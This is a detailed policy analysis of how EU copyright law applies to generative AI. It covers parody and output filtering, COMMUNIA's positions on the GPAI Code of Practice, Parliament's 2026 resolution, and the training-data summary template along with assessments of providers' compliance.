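Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rewrite a current love song as a complaint about late trains. The result keeps the structure of the chorus and several of its lines. Those lines are original enough for copyright protection, so the first condition holds. The user named the song, which rules out independent creation. Whether the result infringes therefore depends on the parody exception. Under the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling in *Deckmyn*, a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The train song probably qualifies, in which case it does not infringe.

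A second user asks for the same lines to print on mugs for sale. The mugs are not a parody and probably infringe, but software that compares lyrics would find the same match with the original in both cases.

COMMUNIA went further in November 2024, when it argued that using an AI system to make a close copy for private consumption infringes no exclusive right. On this view, copyright becomes relevant only when the user copies the output again or shares it. This is doubtful as a general statement, because the EU's reproduction right covers copies "by any means and in any form", and private copying is lawful only where a national exception permits it. The argument also covers only the user. A company that charges for access to a chatbot may itself be responsible for the copy, and it cannot assume that its customer's exception protects it.

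Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* supports COMMUNIA's view that resemblance alone is not enough, though it concerns the separate right of press publishers. He considered chatbots that fetch articles from the web to answer questions. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that such a chatbot can infringe by getting round a paywall or a block on bots, or through its answers. The Kluwer Copyright Blog explains that the answers infringe only if the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in responses to related questions, to the point where readers no longer need the original. The facts in the article remain free for anyone to use.

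This test is demanding, as the publisher's own example shows. Its website had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. According to Rijo, the Advocate General thought that this answer did not appear to infringe. But paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful, so a filter that looked only for copied sentences could miss infringements and block lawful quotations.

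### What the Article 17 dispute taught COMMUNIA

COMMUNIA's distrust of filters came from the dispute over Article 17 of the CDSM Directive. In September 2024 it therefore asked for safeguards modelled on the best national laws implementing that article. These would include protections before a system blocks anything, such as an exemption for output that is likely to be lawful, and protections afterwards, such as a complaint procedure for users. Providers that also run their own AI systems would have to provide these safeguards even if they filtered voluntarily.

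The comparison with Article 17 is useful but inexact. A filter on a video platform blocks something a person has already made. When an AI system refuses a request, the user can still write the parody without it, so the refusal usually interferes less with expression. It matters more to people who depend on the tool, perhaps because they cannot draw or play an instrument.

However, Article 17 expressly protects quotation, criticism and parody, and the EU legislature debated those protections before adopting them. The AI Act has no equivalent protections for AI output. In November 2024 COMMUNIA argued that a code of practice should not introduce filtering duties without legislation, because filters put fundamental rights at risk.

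The final Code contains none of the user safeguards COMMUNIA requested. Measure 1.5 requires signatories to set up a complaint procedure, but only for rightsholders. The songwriter can therefore complain to the provider about the mugs, but the Code gives no such right to the user whose train parody disappears.

### Whether the AI Act covers output at all

COMMUNIA also argued that the output measures had no legal basis, because Article 53(1)(c) deals with the material that goes into a model and does not target infringement in its output. It therefore asked for the removal of Measures 2.9 and 2.10 of the second draft.

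The article's wording goes against this reading. It requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright and related rights", then adds "in particular" the duty to respect opt-outs. The opt-out is one example of what the policy must cover, and EU copyright law plainly applies to copies that an AI system produces. The Chairs followed the broader reading. Their recitals list the general copyright directive of 2001 and the directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, alongside the CDSM Directive, among the most relevant laws.

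A narrower form of COMMUNIA's objection still holds. The duty falls on model providers, as the European Commission confirmed in its reply to Parliament, so the article is a weak basis for making them supervise every business that builds on their models. A policy for complying with copyright law also need not prevent output that the law allows. Both points count against the first draft, and the second counts against any standard based on similarity alone. Neither is a strong objection to Measure 1.4, which requires providers to control their own models and covers only infringing reproduction. If the Munich court is right that models can contain copies, the case for safeguards inside the model is even stronger, because the provider made those copies.

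### Terms for open-source models

Measure 2.10 of the second draft would have required signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions. Open-source providers could not do this, because a licence must allow use for any purpose to qualify as open source. COMMUNIA also pointed out that many of these providers release a model without running any service to which an acceptable use policy could apply.

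The third draft exempted open-source providers from the prohibition. The final Code keeps the exemption but adds a lighter duty to tell users, in the model's documentation, that infringing uses are prohibited. Such a notice restates the law and does not change the licence.

The exemption covers only the contractual terms. Open-source signatories must still build technical safeguards under Measure 1.4(1)(a), which is harder for them than for a company with a closed chatbot. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the provider's filter, so a safeguard must be trained into the model to have much effect, and later users may be able to undo even that. The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate and proportionate", which lets the AI Office take this difficulty into account.

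### Measure 1.4 and Parliament's resolution in 2026

The signatories discussed Measure 1.4 with the Commission on 13 March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*, they compared methods for reducing copyright risks in output at several stages, from selecting training data to deploying the finished system. This suggests that they treat the measure as covering filters in finished products as well as changes to the model.

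Three days earlier, the European Parliament had adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It began as an own-initiative (INI) report by the German member Axel Voss. Such reports do not oblige the Commission to propose legislation.

The resolution's position on AI output is close to COMMUNIA's. It urges the Commission to explore measures against infringing output, as long as they do not prevent lawful output. Its list of lawful purposes includes private use, quotation, criticism, parody, pastiche and incidental inclusion. The resolution welcomes the general direction of the Code's copyright chapter but notes "remaining shortcomings" and asks signatories to give rightsholders a complaint procedure with time limits.

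Other parts of the resolution favour rightsholders more clearly. Parliament considers current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI companies and wants an additional legal framework. It asks for EU copyright law to apply to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained. It also proposes that if a provider has not fully met the resolution's transparency requirements, courts should presume that the provider used a rightsholder's works unless it proves otherwise.

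On 26 January 2026, two days before the vote in Parliament's legal affairs committee, COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026) recommended rejecting the report because it disregarded existing law and created more uncertainty than it resolved. After the committee adopted amendments, a second COMMUNIA post, *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026), subtitled "After the vote", welcomed several of them. The committee had recognised that the TDM exceptions cover AI training, dropped a demand for immediate mandatory compensation, and strengthened the protection of users. COMMUNIA thought the last change might improve on current law.

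COMMUNIA was less enthusiastic by March. Its *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) called the user protections "modest improvements" and the overall result disappointing. COMMUNIA's main concern was the demand that press and news media have "full control" over AI uses of their content. It feared that this could take news out of the TDM exceptions altogether and prevent developers from training on publicly available information.

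The adopted resolution only partly supports that fear. For training, it bases the media's control on a working way to exclude their content, which is compatible with an opt-out. It requires express consent only for uses beyond training, such as fetching articles to answer a question. But COMMUNIA's more hopeful claim, that Parliament had confirmed that the exceptions apply to training, is also stronger than the text, which notes "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to AI training and asks for swift clarification.

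In its reply, the European Commission promised a study of technologies that can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI output "without affecting legitimate uses". The results are to guide how signatories carry out Measure 1.4. The study could test COMMUNIA's central factual claim, that automatic tools cannot reliably distinguish a parody from a copy. COMMUNIA based that claim on the filters available during the Article 17 debate, and current language models can analyse context in ways those filters could not. But even a better filter would make mistakes, and users would still need a way to challenge them.

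## What AI companies must disclose about training data and opt-outs

An illustrator who has opted out of AI training needs to know what a company trained its models on and how it handles opt-outs (which crawlers it runs, which signals they obey and since when) to find out whether it respected the opt-out. The voluntary Code covers how companies handle opt-outs, while the mandatory template covers training data and includes a few questions about opt-outs.

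### What the Code says about opt-out compliance

Under the Code's second draft, signatories would have published a summary of their internal copyright policy (Measure 2.2) and information about how they comply with opt-outs (Measure 2.8). In its January 2025 answers, COMMUNIA found the details inconsistent. Measure 2.8 called for the names of all crawlers, but a performance indicator elsewhere in the draft covered only "new or modified" crawlers and let signatories record them in an internal document. COMMUNIA proposed a single public summary that would contain at least:

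- the websites that the signatory excludes from crawling as piracy sites;
- all the crawlers it uses;
- the opt-out signals it honours besides robots.txt, and the date from which it has honoured each one.

The dates matter because a company may start to obey a signal long after rightsholders begin to use it. If the illustrator embedded an opt-out in picture files in 2024 and the company began reading such signals in 2026, its crawlers may have copied the pictures in between.

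The third draft weakened both measures. It only encouraged signatories to publish the policy summary. On opt-outs, they would take "reasonable measures to enable affected rightsholders to obtain information", with publication as one example. COMMUNIA considered the second draft unsatisfactory too, but thought it at least met some of rightsholders' needs without overburdening providers. The new wording also left a practical problem, because rightsholders often cannot tell whether a crawler has affected them until they have the information. It did not cover researchers and journalists who want to check a company's conduct, since they are not rightsholders in the works concerned.

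COMMUNIA said the final Code kept this approach and dropped all public disclosure commitments, which it called a missed opportunity. This is somewhat overstated, because the final Measure 1.3(4) specifies publication as the way to inform affected rightsholders, whereas the third draft gave it only as an example. COMMUNIA's complaint is correct for the policy summary, which remains optional, and for the list of excluded piracy sites, which signatories need not publish.

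### Whether the Code could go beyond the AI Act

COMMUNIA's request for disclosure is hard to reconcile with its position on AI output. It argued that output measures had "no place in the code" because they went beyond Article 53(1)(c), but it also wanted the Code to add public disclosures beyond the only one the Act requires, the training-data summary in Article 53(1)(d).

COMMUNIA answered that Article 56, the provision on codes of practice, allows a code to contain extra disclosure commitments as long as they contribute to the proper application of the Act. It noted that the Chairs had apparently agreed at first, since their first two drafts contained such commitments. In its January 2025 slides, the European AI Office also cited Article 56 to say that the Code could include further voluntary commitments on the summary's level of detail.

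This is a good argument for disclosure, but it also supports COMMUNIA's opponents on output, because if a code may go beyond the letter of the Act to help apply it, signatories can also promise safeguards against infringing output. COMMUNIA can reply that publishing crawler names helps apply the opt-out duty in Article 53(1)(c), whereas output safeguards do not help apply any duty in that article. The reply is consistent, but it depends on COMMUNIA's narrow reading of the article, which the wording does not support well. A better reason to treat the two differently is that a filter can block a lawful parody, while a published list of crawlers restricts nobody's speech. That is a policy reason, however, and does not show that output measures fall outside the Act.

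### What COMMUNIA wanted in the training-data summary

In September 2024, COMMUNIA asked that the template require a list of the main datasets and a description of all other sources, at every stage of training. It wanted enough technical detail to serve researchers, users and people whose personal data a model may contain, as well as creators, because privacy, research and free expression also depend on this information.

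COMMUNIA's account of its submission adds that, for each source, providers should disclose the type of data, when they collected it and the cut-off date for opt-outs. For scraped data, they should explain their crawling method and give a weighted list of the top domains, showing how much each site contributed. For licensed data, they should name the licensor and state whether the licence is exclusive. An exclusive licence to a newspaper archive, for instance, would prevent competing developers from licensing it.

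COMMUNIA also wanted companies that run their own AI systems to describe their safeguards for users, because filters might block lawful uses. It said companies should not be able to cite trade secrets to withhold any of this.

### From the January 2025 outline to the final template

The AI Office presented an outline of the template on 17 January 2025 and gave stakeholders two weeks to comment. COMMUNIA does not appear to have published a submission, but its member Open Future published one with the Mozilla Foundation.

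| Subject | COMMUNIA's request, September 2024 | Outline, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name the main ones | Name those above 5% of the data in this category | Name those above 3% of the public data for any one type of content |
| Licensed data | Licensor, and whether the licence is exclusive | Total size for each type of content | Whether licences exist, and for which types of content |
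| Other private datasets | Name the main ones | Name those above 5% | Name the main ones only if they are publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Weighted list of top domains | Top 10% for each type of content | Top 10% by size of content, "in a representative manner" across types |
| Scraped websites, small and medium-sized firms | No separate request | Top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower, unless the model poses systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |

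In *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Open Future asked for a list of every dataset. It warned that a provider could evade the 5% threshold by splitting a large collection into smaller ones, for example by dividing Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by language or domain ending. It also pointed out that a single threshold would hide text datasets, because text takes up much less space than video.

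The final template deals with both problems. It measures each dataset against others of the same type and instructs providers not to split datasets. It doesn't require the complete list, though, and even a 3% threshold can leave large datasets unnamed. For example, a company that trains on public text datasets totaling 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, must name those of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, at 125,000 tokens each, comes to 25 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The company can leave it unnamed and mention it only in a general description of its smaller datasets.

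The final template is weaker than the outline in other respects. Companies report the amount of training data in three very broad ranges instead of giving a figure. Under the outline, they would also have explained how they remove opted-out works after collecting them, but the final template covers only measures taken before and during collection. The Code has the same gap, since it includes no commitment about copies already in a company's datasets.

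The template does, however, restore part of what COMMUNIA lost in the Code on opt-outs. Providers must name their crawlers, describe their behaviour and state which opt-out signals they honour, whether or not they have signed the Code. They do not have to say when they began honouring each signal or which piracy sites they exclude. The template also has no required field for user safeguards.

### How many domains a company must name

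If a large company trains on pages from 1,000,000 domains, it must name the top 100,000. A small firm must name the top 5% of its domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. With the same crawl, it would name 1,000, because 5% would be 50,000. If it used only 10,000 domains, it would name 500.

The result also depends on how a company ranks the domains. Suppose 900,000 of the large company's domains supplied only text and the other 100,000 only images. If the company ranks each type separately, it names 90,000 text sites and 10,000 image sites. If it ranks them together by file size, the image sites could fill all 100,000 places, because images take up far more space than text, and a novelist would find no text sites on the list.

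Such a lopsided list arguably conflicts with the template's phrase "in a representative manner", but companies have no method to follow. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) criticised the wording for letting them choose the measure that reveals least. Open Future had itself proposed listing the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content, a lower percentage than the final rule requires. It objected that the rule does not tell companies to count each type separately. Bertuzzi's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025) reported that the Commission was preparing further guidance.

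However the domains are ranked, the large company leaves 900,000 of them unnamed, probably including the illustrator's personal website. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recommends but does not require that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. If a company refuses, the rightsholder would have to rely on other legal remedies, such as the right to information under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property.

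COMMUNIA reported that in 2025 civil society organisations and rightsholders wanted complete lists of both domains and datasets. COMMUNIA itself had asked in 2024 for only the top domains, which was closer to the AI Office's outline. A complete list would help owners of small websites most, and outsiders could use it to check whether a company had applied a threshold honestly. COMMUNIA's weighted list would have shown how heavily a model relied on each major site. The final template provides neither a complete list nor a weighted one.

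Even a complete list of domains would not identify individual works. If the illustrator's pictures are on a large image-sharing platform and the list includes that platform, the illustrator can tell that the company took something from it, but not whose pictures it took.

### Trade secrets and the burden on companies

Model providers opposed naming any scraped domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as "main" or "large", according to COMMUNIA. The European AI Office's slides summarise their concern that detailed disclosure could create security vulnerabilities and help competitors, which is why they wanted a broad definition of trade secrets. They particularly objected to revealing individual works or web addresses, the exact proportions of their data and how they process it.

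The AI Office tried to make companies disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The European Commission explained that the Act calls for a summary, not a list of individual works. It therefore required more detail about public datasets, whose contents anyone can already inspect, and did not ask for the exact mix of sources. The Commission said it set a lower limit for small firms because compiling the list is a burden.

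This compromise is reasonable for the proportions in a training mix, which competitors could copy and rightsholders rarely need. It is harder to defend for the names of websites, because a website's operator can often see a crawler's visits in the server's records. The complete list could still reveal how a company chooses its sources, but that concern applies less to the very large sites that every developer is likely to crawl.

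The Commission required little disclosure about licensed data, reasoning that rightsholders are parties to the licences and already know about them. But an author whose publisher or collecting society signed the licence may not know about it. The reasoning also does not address COMMUNIA's question about exclusivity, which matters more to competitors and the public than to the parties.

### What companies have published

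Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began, and may leave gaps in these summaries if they explain why they cannot supply the information. The largest developers mostly ignored the template for newer models in the first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty.

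Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first systematic assessment of providers' training-data summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether a provider gave a contact address. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave important questions more weight. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). One researcher scored each document and a second verified the scores.

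A search in January 2026 found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from other developers. A Microsoft document on the Phi-4 model was also assessed. It resembled the template but did not claim to be a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
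| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The four high scores are evidence against the claim that the template is too burdensome, since small and open developers completed it. They are weaker evidence about trade secrets, because these developers had less reason to keep their data confidential. Bria trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data, so its high score does not mean that it revealed much. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, and the researchers could not check the answers against the training data. The researchers chose the scoring weights without testing them with rightsholders or providers. Mozilla funded the study, and Gahntz had also worked on Open Future's feedback on the outline.

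Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August that most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Companies often named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so outsiders could not look up which pages that version contained. The group also found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

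AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab has graded. The 80 include summaries from Meta and xAI, neither of which signed the Code's copyright chapter. The tally also lists 46 models whose summaries appear to be missing, but this figure is preliminary because one summary can cover several related models.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's EU release, is a good example of the newer documents. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says the crawler obeys robots.txt. It reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The template asks for the top domains, but OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The illustrator could use the summary to block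 GPTBot in future, but not to find out whether OpenAI had already used a particular website.

The template requires companies to list the top 10% of domain names and gives "example.com" as a model entry. OpenAI could point out that the European Commission's notice refers to a summary of the domain list "in a summarised narrative form". But the Commission also suggests supplying the list as a downloadable file, which would make little sense if a sentence about kinds of website were enough.

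The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests that month also covered copyright compliance, though the Commission did not name the companies. The AI Accountability Lab says that the AI Office is investigating the public summaries of training data in particular. The AI Office will not check whether a company trained on a specific work, but it can order a company to correct an incomplete summary. It can see that a list of domains is missing without access to the training data.
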